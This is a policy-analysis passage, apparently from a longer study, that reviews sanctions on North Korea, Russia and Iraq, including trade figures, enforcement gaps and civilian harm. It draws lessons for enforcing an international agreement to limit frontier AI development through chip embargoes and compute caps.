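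The dispute over enrichment suggests that states imposing sanctions should ask for a cap that leaves the target something of value. A state might agree to keep running its existing models and train only smaller ones, but refuse to close its AI industry. Setting the cap would be harder than it was for Iran, because physicists can calculate how far uranium enriched to 3.67% is from a bomb, and AI researchers have no equivalent calculation for models.

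## Sanctions on North Korea, a state that accepts isolation

Iran negotiated because it wanted to sell its oil again. North Korea had less trade to lose, and when the UN Security Council banned most of it, the government kept its nuclear weapons and looked for money elsewhere. Britain's UN ambassador called the sanctions of September 2017 the most stringent the UN had placed on any nation this century, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Imposes Fresh Sanctions on Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2017). Between 2006 and 2017, while the Council was tightening sanctions, North Korea tested six nuclear devices. It also fired more than 120 ballistic missiles, according to the MSMT, a sanctions-monitoring team run by 11 governments.

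### The resolutions and the tests

Every nuclear test led to a new resolution. The table follows the list in the *2020 Defence White Paper* of South Korea's Ministry of National Defense and leaves out three resolutions that added little.

| Test or launch | Resolution | Delay | Main new measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| First nuclear test, 9 October 2006 | 1718 | 5 days | Bans on heavy weapons, missile technology and luxury goods; asset freezes |
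| Second nuclear test, 25 May 2009 | 1874 | 18 days | Wider arms embargo; ban on financial services that could help the weapons programmes; a panel of experts |
| Third nuclear test, 12 February 2013 | 2094 | 23 days | Tighter limits on banks and on nuclear and missile goods |
| Fourth nuclear test, 6 January 2016 | 2270 | 56 days | Compulsory cargo searches; first limits on mineral exports |
| Fifth nuclear test, 9 September 2016 | 2321 | 82 days | Cap on coal exports; ban on copper, nickel, silver and zinc |
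| Long-range missile launches, 4 and 28 July 2017 | 2371 | 8 days after the second | Ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
| Sixth nuclear test, 3 September 2017 | 2375 | 8 days | Ban on textile exports and new work permits; refined oil capped at 2 million barrels a year |
| Long-range missile launch, 29 November 2017 | 2397 | 23 days | Refined oil capped at 500,000 barrels; ban on exports of food and machinery; workers abroad to go home within two years |

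For the first ten years the Council mostly restricted weapons, the goods and money for making them, and luxuries. It began to restrict the ordinary economy only in March 2016, after four nuclear tests. The near-total sanctions that followed did not reverse a programme that already had a bomb, but the case can't show whether similar sanctions would have stopped the programme in 2006.

By September 2017 the UN Security Council had banned 90% of North Korea's exports, according to the US ambassador, Nikki Haley. That left the Council with few further sanctions to threaten. When North Korea resumed long-range missile tests in 2022, the US proposed more sanctions, but China and Russia vetoed them.

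### The fall in trade

North Korea's recorded exports fell by 86% in 2018, to $243 million, and its total trade fell by almost half, according to figures from South Korea's trade promotion agency reported by The Japan Times (2019). China was responsible for most of the drop. Its imports from North Korea fell by 88% that year, while its exports to North Korea fell by only 34%, according to the economist William Brown. South Korea's central bank estimated that the North Korean economy shrank by 3.5% in 2017 and 4.1% in 2018. Those estimates are rough because North Korea publishes no economic statistics, and drought also contributed to the 2018 contraction (Katzeff Silberstein, 2019, *North Korea's economic contraction in 2018*).

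The damage seems to have had some political effect. In April 2018 Kim Jong Un announced a halt to nuclear and long-range missile tests, though only after his government had declared its nuclear force complete. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, he offered to dismantle the Yongbyon nuclear complex if the UN lifted the main economic sanctions of 2016 and 2017. President Trump wanted more, and the summit ended without an agreement. Kim's request for relief suggests that the sanctions hurt. But his offer would have left North Korea with its existing weapons and its other enrichment sites, so sanctions might at most have achieved a limit on the programme.

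The government then voluntarily cut trade further by closing its borders against Covid-19 in January 2020. Exports fell to $89 million that year and $82 million in 2021, a third of their 2018 level, according to the trade figures in Sputnik's *朝鲜去年对华贸易占比高达98.2%* (2026). A foreign trade ban is unlikely to frighten a government that can do this and stay firmly in control.

North Korea's exports recovered to $469 million in 2025, an eight-year high according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea's exports hit 8-year high in 2025* (2026), but still about a quarter of the 2017 figure. The bans continue to shape official trade, and the largest export in 2025 was processed down and feathers, whereas coal and clothing used to lead. Even so, South Korea's central bank estimates that the economy has grown by more than 3% in each of the past three years and is now larger than in 2017, according to The Korea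 Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026).

### Why the pressure did not change policy

North Korea's leaders believe that nuclear weapons guarantee their survival. When NATO bombed Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry said that Libya's disarmament deal had been a trick to make the country easier to invade. The killing of Iran's supreme leader in 2026 probably strengthened that belief. In October 2026 a foreign ministry spokesperson said that sanctions would not affect the country's position as a nuclear weapons state, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026). Governments tend to say such things whether or not sanctions hurt, so Kim's terms in Hanoi are better evidence, because he did not offer to disarm even when the pressure was heaviest.

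Most of the cost of the sanctions fell on people who could not change the policy. Iranian voters could at least elect a president who promised sanctions relief, but North Koreans have no contested elections. The government had also survived a famine in the 1990s that killed hundreds of thousands of people, and it kept working on the bomb throughout. It can pass hardship on to its citizens. From those it sends abroad to work, it takes 80% to 90% of their wages, according to MSMT's *The DPRK’s Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). (The DPRK is North Korea's official name, abbreviated.)

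China voted for all of the sanctions but never wanted them to bring down North Korea. At the vote in September 2017, its ambassador said China hoped the US would not try to change or collapse the government in Pyongyang. Although the sanctions banned 90% of North Korea's exports, the September resolution let countries keep selling it as much crude oil, its most important fuel supply, as they had in the previous year.

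Enforcement has since weakened. South Korean intelligence believes that North Korea exported 1.5 million tons of coal in 2025, despite the complete ban, and that China and Russia sold it more than seven times the refined oil the UN allows (The Korea Times, *N. Korea exports 1.5 mil. tons of coal in 2025 despite sanctions*, 2026). That is more than 3.5 million barrels, well above even the looser limit of September 2017. China accounted for 98% of North Korea's recorded trade in 2025. *Tungsten and eyelashes* (Ji, 2026) reported that trade between the two countries was at a nine-year high when Xi Jinping visited Pyongyang in June 2026.

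Russia also voted for the sanctions, but later became a major customer of North Korea's weapons industry because it needed ammunition for its war in Ukraine. MSMT's first report found that North Korea had supplied Russia with at least 100 ballistic missiles, 9 million shells and rockets, and more than 11,000 troops (Euromaidan Press' *North Korea’s troops, shells, missiles aided Russia in war against Ukraine*). South Korea's central bank attributes part of North Korea's recent growth to trade with Russia. North Korea could not have counted on this in 2017, but a government that can withstand sanctions for years has a fair chance that some powerful country will come to need it.

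### How the UN lost its monitors

From 2009 a UN panel of experts investigated breaches of the sanctions and reported on them to the Security Council. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel's mandate, and China abstained. Russia had wanted the sanctions themselves to come up for regular renewal. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022, since updated), the US, South Korea and others said Russia wanted to hide its purchases of North Korean weapons. The panel closed on 30 April.

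Russia could end the monitoring with a single veto because the Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate about once a year. It could not end the sanctions that way, since they have no expiry date and the US, Britain or France could block a resolution to lift them. An AI agreement could avoid this weakness by giving inspectors a permanent mandate that only a vote of the members can end.

In October 2024, 11 governments set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to continue the UN panel's monitoring, according to Security Council Report's *August 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The 11 include the US, South Korea, Japan, Britain and France, but not China or Russia. The UN panel had included a Chinese and a Russian expert, which made its findings harder to dismiss as one side's view. MSMT relies on open sources and information from its member governments, and it acknowledges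 that it can't independently verify every media report it uses.

MSMT's latest report, published on 16 September 2026, is about North Koreans working abroad. The UN had ordered all countries to send them home by the end of 2019. MSMT estimates that between 35,600 and 101,280 were still working in at least 17 countries, about 98% of them in China and Russia, and that they earned the government $450 million to $800 million in 2025. The ranges are wide because outsiders can see so little of this work. Russia has disguised workers as students, and some of them build military drones there.

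Publicity has had some effect on smaller countries. Vietnam, Laos, Pakistan and Argentina took action after an October 2025 MSMT report on North Korean hackers and IT workers (Greig, *Nations take action on North Korean IT workers after UN report*, 2026). But a published report does little when the main offenders are permanent members of the Security Council. North Korea responded to the September report by saying that no new sanctions would block its development (Daily Maverick, *North Korea says new sanctions cannot block development, KCNA reports*, 2026).

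### Stolen cryptocurrency

Financial sanctions work because banks can refuse payments. Cryptocurrency is digital money recorded by a network of computers, so anyone who controls it, including a thief, can send it abroad without a bank's approval. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) attributes thefts of $1.2 billion in 2024 and at least $1.65 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to North Korea, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US government puts the total for 2025 at more than $2 billion (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). That is more than four times North Korea's recorded export earnings that year, and close to its recorded trade deficit of $2.2 billion.

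In a far larger theft on about 29 October 2026, hackers took cryptocurrency from Binance, the world's largest exchange, and the FBI blamed North Korea, as Radcliffe reported in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft*. Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*, gives the amount as more than $6.3 billion. If the FBI is right, this one theft brought North Korea more than twice the value of its recorded imports for all of 2025 and nearly a fifth of its estimated national income.

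North Korea may never be able to spend much of the stolen cryptocurrency. The thieves must exchange it for ordinary money to buy most goods, and the FBI has published a list of addresses and asked exchanges to block payments from them. Some of the money will be lost to freezes and middlemen, but even half of it would exceed the country's annual import bill. A plan to stop a forbidden programme by bankrupting the state therefore looks weak against a government with skilled hackers.

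### How far the comparison with AI holds

North Korea could build a bomb largely from what it had at home. It mined its own uranium and used a small reactor, based on a British design from the 1950s, to make plutonium, a few kilograms of which are enough for a bomb. The Soviet Union did train North Korea's scientists, and the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan supplied centrifuges, but once the country had the knowledge and the machines, a trade ban could not take them away.

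Frontier AI has so far been different, because nearly every leading developer has depended on chips from a few firms. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, or 5% of the haul from Binance, but North Korea would have difficulty finding someone to sell them. A government that valued AI as highly as North Korea values its bomb would probably also ignore the economic cost of sanctions, but it could still fail to develop frontier AI for lack of hardware.

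The states imposing sanctions would also benefit more from the passage of time than they did with North Korea. A bomb from 2017 still deters an invasion, but AI advances so quickly that a model from that year is useless against current ones. A state that wanted to stay at the frontier would therefore need new chips every year or two.

This advantage is much smaller if the agreement sets a low cap. A thousand H100s could reach Scher and colleagues' cap in a month. They would fill about 125 servers and weigh around 16 tonnes, roughly one lorry load. North Korea moves 1.5 million tons of banned coal a year. Chips have far fewer sellers than coal has buyers, but an embargo that has to stop every lorry load will sometimes fail. An embargo has a much better chance of stopping a state from assembling hundreds of thousands of chips. Sanctions are therefore most useful if dangerous AI requires very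 large clusters, but better algorithms are steadily reducing the number of chips needed.

Other developments could end the advantage sooner. A country outside the coalition might make competitive chips and sell them to the violator, much as Russia broke with the sanctions it had voted for. The violator could rent computing power abroad under false names, which North Korean IT workers already use to get jobs. It could also steal a finished model, which takes far fewer chips to run than to train. A chip embargo would not prevent such theft, so the developers' security would matter as much as the sanctions.

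## Sanctions on Russia, a large economy, since 2022

North Korea's leaders could accept isolation partly because their country had little trade to lose, whereas Russia had a great deal. In 2021 Russia was the world's eleventh-largest economy, and oil and gas supplied more than a third of its federal budget. The sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022 are therefore the best available test of economic pressure on a major economy. The threat of sanctions did not prevent the invasion, and the sanctions had not ended the war by December 2026. They have deprived Russia of money and equipment, but how much that has mattered is disputed.

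### The threat before the invasion

The United States expected the invasion and spent months threatening sanctions. In a video call on 7 December 2021, President Biden warned Vladimir Putin of strong economic measures. Biden's national security adviser said the US was ready to do things it had held back from in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. Five days later, the G7 promised "massive consequences and severe cost". Over the next two months, officials described export controls on chips, sanctions on large banks and an end to Nord Stream 2, a finished but unopened gas pipeline to Germany.

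Putin had reasons to discount all this. The sanctions of 2014 had been mild, and European energy companies signed up to Nord Stream 2 the following year. Russia planned the war on the assumption that Kyiv would fall within days. Other governments might then have accepted the result and let the sanctions fade. In the deterrence model's terms, Putin probably expected a large gain (B) and a small yearly cost (c). On 21 February he told Russians that the West would find a pretext for sanctions whatever Russia did. He may have said this only to justify the invasion, but a leader who believed it would see no reward for holding back.

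The governments making the threat were visibly divided. On the day of the invasion, Biden said that Europe did not want to cut Russia off from SWIFT. The allies had not publicly threatened the most damaging measure, the freeze on central bank reserves. They agreed on it the weekend after the invasion, and Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said in March that nobody forecasting sanctions had imagined it.

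A penalty can't deter a target that doesn't expect it. But if the US had announced the freeze on Russia's central bank reserves in January 2022, Russia could have moved much of the money before the war. Any threat against assets that can be moved has the same problem, because the warning needed to deter the target also gives it a chance to move them.

Nobody knows whether a clearer threat would have stopped Putin from invading Ukraine. He kept fighting after the consequences became known, which suggests that he valued the goal highly. But it is easier for a leader to call off an invasion beforehand than to retreat publicly once it has begun, so his persistence doesn't prove that he could not have been deterred in January 2022.

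### Frozen reserves and disconnected banks

Russia had used the eight years since it annexed Crimea to prepare for further sanctions. Its central bank raised its reserves from about $360 billion in 2015 to about $640 billion, cut the dollar's share and bought gold and Chinese yuan. The country also built its own payment card network and interbank messaging system. Even so, the sanctioning countries could freeze about half of the reserves, mostly those held in euros.

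The freeze did most of its damage in the first weeks. The rouble fell from about 80 to the dollar to 120, and the central bank raised its interest rate from 9.5% to 20% to stop a run on the banks. The government made exporters exchange 80% of their foreign earnings for roubles. By the end of April the rouble was stronger than before the invasion. Russia recovered quickly because foreigners kept buying its oil and gas at high prices while its imports collapsed. In 2022 it earned over $220 billion more abroad than it spent there, nearly three-quarters of the sum the allies had frozen.

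Russia still can't use the frozen money to cover its deficits. In 2024 the G7 agreed to lend Ukraine $50 billion and to repay the loan from profits on the assets. In December 2025 the EU made its part of the freeze indefinite, which ended the need for all its members to renew it every six months. (A later section considers reserves that states pledge in advance.)

The SWIFT measure was narrower. The EU's first list of seven banks left out Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and Gazprombank, because Europe paid for energy through them. The EU added Sberbank three months later. A bank without SWIFT can still send payment instructions, but more slowly and at higher cost. The US also froze the assets of the banks on the list, so the effect of losing SWIFT is hard to isolate.

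The clearest change is in the currencies Russia uses. At the start of 2022, its exporters received more than four-fifths of their payments in the currencies of countries that went on to impose sanctions. By 2024 that share had fallen to about a fifth, and most of the other payments were in roubles and yuan. A second round of bank cut-offs would therefore disrupt a smaller share of export payments.

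### Chips and machine tools

On the day of the invasion, the US restricted sales of chips, computers and other technology to Russia. It also applied its foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to goods made abroad with US technology. More than 30 other countries adopted similar controls. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, stopped making processors that Russian firms had designed, and Russia had no factory that could make them.

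However, weapons mostly need simpler parts. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examined 27 Russian weapons and other military systems in 2022 and found at least 450 different foreign components, most of them from American companies. Many were ordinary chips that distributors sell worldwide.

Imports fell steeply and then mostly recovered. In June 2022 the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said that worldwide chip exports to Russia had dropped by 90%. A study by the Kyiv School of Economics and the Yermak-McFaul group of sanctions experts found that in the first ten months of 2023, Russia's imports of the goods most useful on the battlefield were worth only 10% less than before the sanctions.

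Most of these goods now came through China and Hong Kong, and others through Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Russia's neighbours. Economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development found that Western exports to Armenia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan jumped after the invasion, especially of goods that Russia could no longer buy directly. China's monthly shipments to Russia of computer-controlled machine tools, which cut precise metal parts, also rose, from about $6.5 million in February 2022 to $68 million in July 2023, according to customs records that the Financial Times examined.

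Russia paid heavily for this. Economists at the Bank of Finland compared what Chinese exporters charged Russia and other customers for goods under Western export controls. Between 2021 and 2024 the prices charged to Russia rose by 87%, and those charged to everyone else by 9%. Relative to other buyers, then, Russia was paying about 72% more than before. (Part of the rise could reflect a shift to better models.)

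Higher prices also mean that import values overstate the quantity of goods Russia received. If the 87% price rise applied to all the battlefield goods in the 2023 study, a 10% fall in value would mean the quantity roughly halved. This is only an illustration, because the two studies cover different goods and years, but it shows that controls can partly succeed in reducing the quantity of imports even when their dollar value falls only slightly.

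Russian factories nevertheless made more weapons. RUSI researchers estimated that production of the Kh-101, a long-range cruise missile, rose from 56 in 2021 to 420 in 2023. The chips are a small part of the missile's cost, so even doubling their price adds little to the total. The controls caused more trouble by delaying deliveries, and from December 2023 American threats against foreign banks that served Russia's arms industry added to the delays.

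### The price cap and the two oil companies

Oil was harder to sanction because Russia produced about a tenth of the world's supply. Removing it would have raised prices everywhere, including in the countries imposing the sanctions. The G7 therefore capped the price instead. From 5 December 2022 the EU stopped buying most seaborne Russian crude. Western shipping firms and insurers could still carry it to other countries, but only if the buyer paid $60 a barrel or less. Russia would earn less on each barrel but would still want to export, since $60 was well above the cost of production.

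In January 2023 Russian crude sold for about $30 a barrel less than Brent, the international benchmark, and Russia's oil and gas tax revenue was 46% lower than a year earlier. Much of this was due to the EU embargo, which suddenly left Russia needing new customers in Asia. Russia and its traders then assembled a "shadow fleet" of mostly old tankers with obscure owners and no Western insurance. By July 2023 Russia's main crude was trading above the price cap. The EU lowered its cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 the following February, but the US did not lower its own.

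By October 2026 Russia was receiving an average of $102.70 a barrel for its oil, according to the *Russia Chartbook* (2026) from KSE Institute, the research arm of the Kyiv School of Economics. Wickenden (2026) found in *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* that tankers owned or insured in G7 and allied countries still carried 37% of Russia's seaborne oil that month. Some cargoes may have been exempt, and refined products have different caps, but it is hard to see how so much oil at that price could comply with the price caps. Wickenden estimates that full enforcement of a $30 crude cap and lower caps on products would have cut Russia's seaborne oil revenue by a quarter.

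The discount on Russian oil measures the sanctions' effect better than the price does, because it excludes changes in the world market. KSE Institute puts the discount at $22.30 a barrel in October, up from a dollar or two before the invasion. At 6.8 million barrels a day, that cost Russian sellers about $4.7 billion in the month, compared with earnings of $21.1 billion. Longer voyages and the risks of using the shadow fleet explain some of the discount, but those are also mostly results of the sanctions.

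On 22 October 2025, the US sanctioned Rosneft and Lukoil, which together exported about half of Russia's crude. President Trump had just called off a summit with Putin, and the Treasury cited Russia's lack of serious commitment to peace. Under the price cap, a buyer who used non-Western ships had run little risk, but now a refinery or bank that dealt with either company could lose its access to the American financial system. Several Indian refiners cut their purchases, the discount on Russian crude passed $20 a barrel, and in January 2026 Russia's oil and gas tax revenue was half what it had been a year earlier. Low world prices and a strong rouble also contributed to the fall in revenue.

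### The economy and the budget

The table uses official Russian figures. The statistics office often revises its growth estimates, sometimes by half a percentage point or more. The figures for 2026 are the latest in *Russia's Budget Deficit Has Increased* (KSE Institute and Charter'97, 2026).

| Year | Economic growth | Inflation at year end | Federal oil and gas revenue, trillion roubles | Federal deficit, share of GDP |
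|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 5.9% | 8.4% | 9.1 | Surplus of 0.4% |
| 2022 | −1.4% | 11.9% | 11.6 | 2.1% |
| 2023 | 4.1% | 7.4% | 8.8 | 1.9% |
| 2024 | 4.3% | 9.5% | 11.1 | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 1.0% | 5.6% | 8.5 | 2.6% |
| 2026 | 1.0% (third quarter) | 6.9% (October) | 6.4 (January to October) | 2.3% (January to October) |

Russia earned more from oil and gas in 2022 than in 2021 because the invasion raised energy prices and the main oil sanctions didn't start until December. Economic growth in 2023 and 2024 came largely from military spending. Armaments count towards GDP but don't raise living standards. The spending also pushed up prices and wages, and the central bank raised its interest rate to 21% in October 2024 to contain inflation. The higher rate slowed the economy in 2025, so sanctions are only one cause of the slowdown.

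The 2026 budget is weaker than one would expect from the oil price. Oil and gas revenue fell by 14% in the first ten months, partly because the state compensates refineries for selling fuel cheaply at home, and those payments rise with world prices. The government now plans a deficit of 7.3 trillion roubles for the year, about twice its original target and roughly 3.2% of GDP. It can't borrow from Western investors, so Russian banks buy its bonds, increasingly with short-term loans from the central bank.

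The trend then reversed, and in November oil and gas revenue was almost 45% higher than a year earlier, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Russia's Oil and Gas Revenue Jumps 45% in November* (2026). This revenue supplied about a fifth of the budget, a much smaller share than before the war, because the government has raised other taxes.

### How the 2026 oil shock changed enforcement

The war on Iran and the near-closure of the Strait of Hormuz made Russian oil more valuable. The US responded by temporarily waiving sanctions on Russian oil cargoes already at sea. The waiver for crude lapsed for the third time on 17 June (The Moscow Times, *White House Allows Russian Oil Sanctions Waiver to Expire for Third Time*, 2026).

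The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that Russia had gained very little, because its oil "was always going to China" and could now go to American allies (as quoted in Space War's *Treasury chief says US may issue country-specific sanction waivers for oil*). If so, the sanctions had been limiting who would buy the oil rather than keeping it off the market, and having fewer buyers lets those who remain demand a discount. Adding buyers should therefore help Russia even if it sells no extra oil.

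Congress, by contrast, passed a law that authorises tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the five largest importers of Russian oil or gas. Trump signed it on 18 September, according to Xinhua's *Trump signs Russia sanctions bill into law* (2026). The law gave the president 30 days to act but broad power to suspend the measures, according to Meduza's *Trump signs Washington’s long-awaited ‘sanctions from hell’ law against Russia* (2026). Three weeks later, after a call with Putin, Trump announced that Russia would supply diesel to the US and other markets. The Treasury licensed the trade until April 2027. On 16 October, two days before the deadline, Trump waived the new law's penalties, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Waives New Russia Duties, Sanctions and Restrictions Under September Law* (2026).

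American diesel cost $6.23 a gallon at the time, and the midterm elections were less than four weeks away (Fortune, *Trump signed sweeping Russia sanctions last month*, 2026). Anderson's *Dissecting Trump's Deal for Russian Diesel* (2026) finds "more smoke than fire" in the deal, except for its effect on Ukraine, and notes that senators from both parties asked Trump to reverse it. According to Wickenden, no Russian diesel reached an American port in October.

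The peace talks make the deal more damaging than the volumes alone would. In October 2025 the US imposed sanctions because Russia would not negotiate seriously, and a month later an American draft peace plan offered to lift sanctions in stages as part of a settlement. In October 2026 the US gave Russia relief for diesel without a settlement. OSW's *Trump–Putin agreement on diesel supplies* (2026), from a Polish state research centre, calls the licence the biggest departure so far from US sanctions policy towards Russia and argues that Moscow will take it as proof that it can separate sanctions from the war by offering the US commercial benefits. Tying relief to the target's behaviour was one of the conditions that went with success in Kilcrease's cases, and here the US granted some relief without that condition.

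Europe also kept buying Russian fuel that it found hard to replace. Wickenden reports that the EU's imports of Russian liquefied gas fell by only 1.2% in the six months after a ban on short-term contracts took effect. The five largest buyers of Russian fossil fuels in October were China, India, the EU, Turkey and South Korea. Tariffs on these buyers would hit several American allies.

Ukrainian drone attacks reduced Russian exports more directly than sanctions did. In August and September, attacks on refineries and ports helped push oil exports down to 6.5 million barrels a day, the lowest since the invasion. Tuapse, once Russia's fourth-largest port for refined products, has shipped none since August. But high prices more than made up for the lost volume. Russia's fossil fuel revenue reached €754 million a day in October, the most since December 2022.

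### Failure or constraint?

People who think the sanctions failed point out that Russia did not withdraw, which was the most important aim, and that it has financed nearly five years of war. Early assessments also badly overstated the economic damage. In April 2022 the IMF expected the Russian economy to shrink by 8.5% that year, but it shrank by 1.4%. A team at Yale led by Jeffrey Sonnenfeld wrote in July 2022 that sanctions and the departure of foreign companies were crippling the economy, but it grew by more than 4% in each of the next two years.

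Defenders reply that the sanctions were meant to make the war more expensive, and that the costs accumulate. Russia sells its oil at a discount, pays a premium for components, and has used up much of its savings. The IMF expects growth of only 0.9% in both 2026 and 2027, despite high energy prices, according to Meduza's *IMF lowers forecast for Russia’s economic growth* (2026). Industries linked to the war have grown quickly while the rest of the economy has been weak (Demokraatti's *Venäjä-ennuste* (2026)).

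The two sides often agree about the facts. Both could cite the forecast by BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, which finds that Russia has more trouble financing its deficit but can still pay for the war and produce what the war needs. They differ mainly over whether to judge the sanctions as coercion or as constraint, and over what would have happened without them.

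Overall output gives only a rough answer to the second question. Just before the invasion, the IMF expected Russia to grow by 2.8% in 2022 and 2.1% in 2023. By the end of 2023, the economy was about 2% smaller than that forecast implied, a modest loss. But military spending boosted output, which hides some of the damage from sanctions, and some of the loss came from the disruption of the war itself, which sanctions did not cause.

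Evidence from weapons factories would be more useful. If the controls constrain Russia, production should slow after governments close a supply route, and factories should switch to worse parts or redesign their products. If the controls only raise costs, output should keep rising and the chips in downed missiles should have recent manufacturing dates. Investigators in Ukraine have repeatedly found chips made after the invasion, so the supply never stopped, but these finds don't show how many more missiles Russia would have built without the controls.

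If sanctions can coerce Russia, it should reduce its demands when its income falls. The closest to a test of this came in the winter of 2025–26, when Russia's oil revenue had halved but it still demanded that Ukraine give up the part of the Donetsk region that Ukraine held. However, the Iran war raised oil prices after only a few months, so the period was too short to show how Russia would have responded to sustained pressure.

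On present evidence, the sanctions have moderately constrained Russia but failed to coerce it. They have affected the prices of its trade much more than the quantities. The added costs matter in a long war, because money spent on middlemen can't buy shells, but this effect is of little use to anyone who needs a target to stop by a particular date.

### What carries over to AI

Russia produced only about 2% of world output when it invaded Ukraine, yet the governments that sanctioned it exempted much of the Russian trade they needed. Giving up trade with China or the US would be far harder for them. Kilcrease argues that the overall balance of economic power between the sanctioning side and its target matters more than any single chokepoint. The West controlled most of the world's tanker insurance but could not fully use that control while it also wanted Russian oil on the market.

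An embargo on AI chips should survive an election or an energy crisis better than the oil sanctions did. Cutting off a country's oil revenue raises fuel prices for voters in the countries that impose the sanctions. A chip embargo reduces chip companies' revenue, and they will lobby against it, but it doesn't make driving or heating more expensive.

The component trade is a less encouraging precedent. If a violator paid the same premium for AI chips that Russia paid for controlled Chinese goods, 10,000 H100s would cost about $530 million instead of $310 million, which many governments could afford. An embargo therefore has to stop the chips from arriving, not just make them more expensive. That should be easier than stopping missile parts, which are cheap and have many possible sellers. An AI embargo more closely resembles the loss of TSMC's services, which Russia could not replace at home,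 than the leaky controls on ordinary components.

A state that planned to break an AI limit would also prepare for sanctions, as Russia did after 2014. It could stockpile chips while sales were still legal and keep its reserves where sanctioning states could not freeze them. It would learn from mild early sanctions what to prepare for. The risk of stockpiling is another reason to limit unmonitored chip stocks from the first day of an agreement.

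No one who designed the Russian sanctions in 2022 could have foreseen the diesel deal, which came about because a war in the Gulf made Washington want Russian fuel. A similar surprise would probably tempt the members of an AI coalition to trade away a penalty for something unrelated. They could make that harder by agreeing at the start that sanctions end only when inspectors confirm that the breach has stopped.

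## Targeted sanctions and the harm to civilians

Most of the sanctions on Russia target particular banks, companies or products, unlike the UN's near-total embargo on Iraq in the 1990s. Governments moved away from such embargoes during that decade, partly because of reports that the Iraq embargo was killing huge numbers of children. The best-known figures later proved false, but targeted sanctions have remained the norm. The members of an AI agreement would also have to decide whether to penalize a whole economy or only the people and firms responsible for a breach.

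### Why embargoes fell out of favour

Before the embargo, Iraq imported about 70% of its food and needed oil sales to pay for imports. Bombing in early 1991 also damaged its electricity, water and sewage systems. *Changing views on child mortality and economic sanctions in Iraq* (Dyson and Cetorelli, 2017) traces how estimates of child deaths rose and then collapsed. In 1995, researchers working with the UN's food agency surveyed households in Baghdad, using field staff from the Iraqi government, and attributed 567,000 child deaths to the sanctions. When interviewers returned to some of the mothers over the next two years, they could not confirm many of the deaths.

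In 1999 Unicef, the UN children's agency, ran a much larger survey, again using government staff in the centre and south of the country. The results implied that young children there were dying at more than twice the rate of ten years earlier. Unicef's director said that 500,000 fewer children would have died between 1991 and 1998 if mortality had kept falling as it did in the 1980s.

Three surveys after the 2003 invasion of Iraq found no such surge in child deaths. They put child mortality in the late 1990s at around 40 deaths per 1,000 births, compared with 131 in the 1999 survey. Dyson and Cetorelli conclude that Saddam Hussein's government rigged the earlier results to get the embargo lifted. The UN quietly revised its own estimates in 2009, but a year later Tony Blair still cited the old rate to defend the invasion.

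The correction doesn't show that the embargo was harmless. *Causes and differentials of childhood mortality in Iraq* cites an Iraqi health ministry analysis which found that health funding fell by 90% during the 1990s. Child mortality also fell more slowly in Iraq than in neighbouring countries. Sanctions may explain some of that gap, but they can't explain all of it, because progress had already slowed in the early 1980s.

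The shift to targeted sanctions also had political reasons. The Iraqi government distributed the food rations and profited from smuggling, so the embargo made ordinary people more dependent on the rulers it was supposed to weaken. From 1998 Switzerland, Germany and Sweden hosted talks on designing narrower financial sanctions, arms embargoes and travel bans. All the UN sanctions programmes created since 1994 began as targeted, though the one on North Korea grew to cover most of its exports.

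According to MERIP's *The Public Health Impact of Sanctions* (2000), embargoes harm health most when many countries join, all goods are covered, the embargo starts suddenly, and the target depends on imports. Countries that need sanctions to work quickly want most of these conditions too. An embargo on AI chips could be sudden and nearly universal without stopping food or medicine, which is a large advantage over the embargo on Iraq.

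### How often UN targeted sanctions work

In *Targeted Sanctions* (2016), Thomas Biersteker, Sue Eckert and Marcos Tourinho divided 23 UN sanctions programmes from 1991 to 2013 into 63 episodes, starting a new one when the sanctions or their purpose changed substantially. They judged each aim separately, and counted an episode as effective only if the UN largely achieved the aim and sanctions made a real contribution. By that test, sanctions were effective about 10% of the time at coercing the target, about 28% at constraining it and about 27% at sending a signal.

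These rates are not comparable with the one-third success rate in older studies. Many of the UN cases were civil wars, where any outside pressure is less likely to work, and the UN also used other measures, such as negotiations or peacekeeping, which contributed to the successes.

Sanctions constrained their targets more often than they coerced them, which supports using sanctions to keep chips from a violator rather than to change its mind, although constraint still failed in nearly three-quarters of attempts. Biersteker, Eckert and Tourinho also found that arms embargoes did little unless the UN added sanctions on individuals or commodities. Sanctioning individuals may therefore help a chip embargo even if it would achieve little by itself.

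### How many people do sanctions kill?

*Effects of international sanctions on age-specific mortality* (Rodríguez, Rendón and Weisbrot, 2025) estimates the deaths associated with sanctions in 152 countries between 1971 and 2021. It uses the Global Sanctions Data Base and counts only sanctions imposed by the US, the EU or the UN. Its basic model compares death rates with and without sanctions in seven age groups. The model adjusts for income, schooling, democracy, war and other conditions, as well as lasting differences between countries and worldwide changes such as better medicine.

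Sanctioned countries are often in trouble already, so they used four methods to separate the effect of sanctions from other causes:

- Entropy balancing gives more weight to unsanctioned cases that resemble the sanctioned ones.
- An event study follows death rates before and after sanctions begin. Infant mortality showed no significant change beforehand, then rose by about 6% in the first three years of economic sanctions and by more than 10% after seven years.
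- Granger tests check the order of events. Past sanctions predicted deaths, but future sanctions did not.
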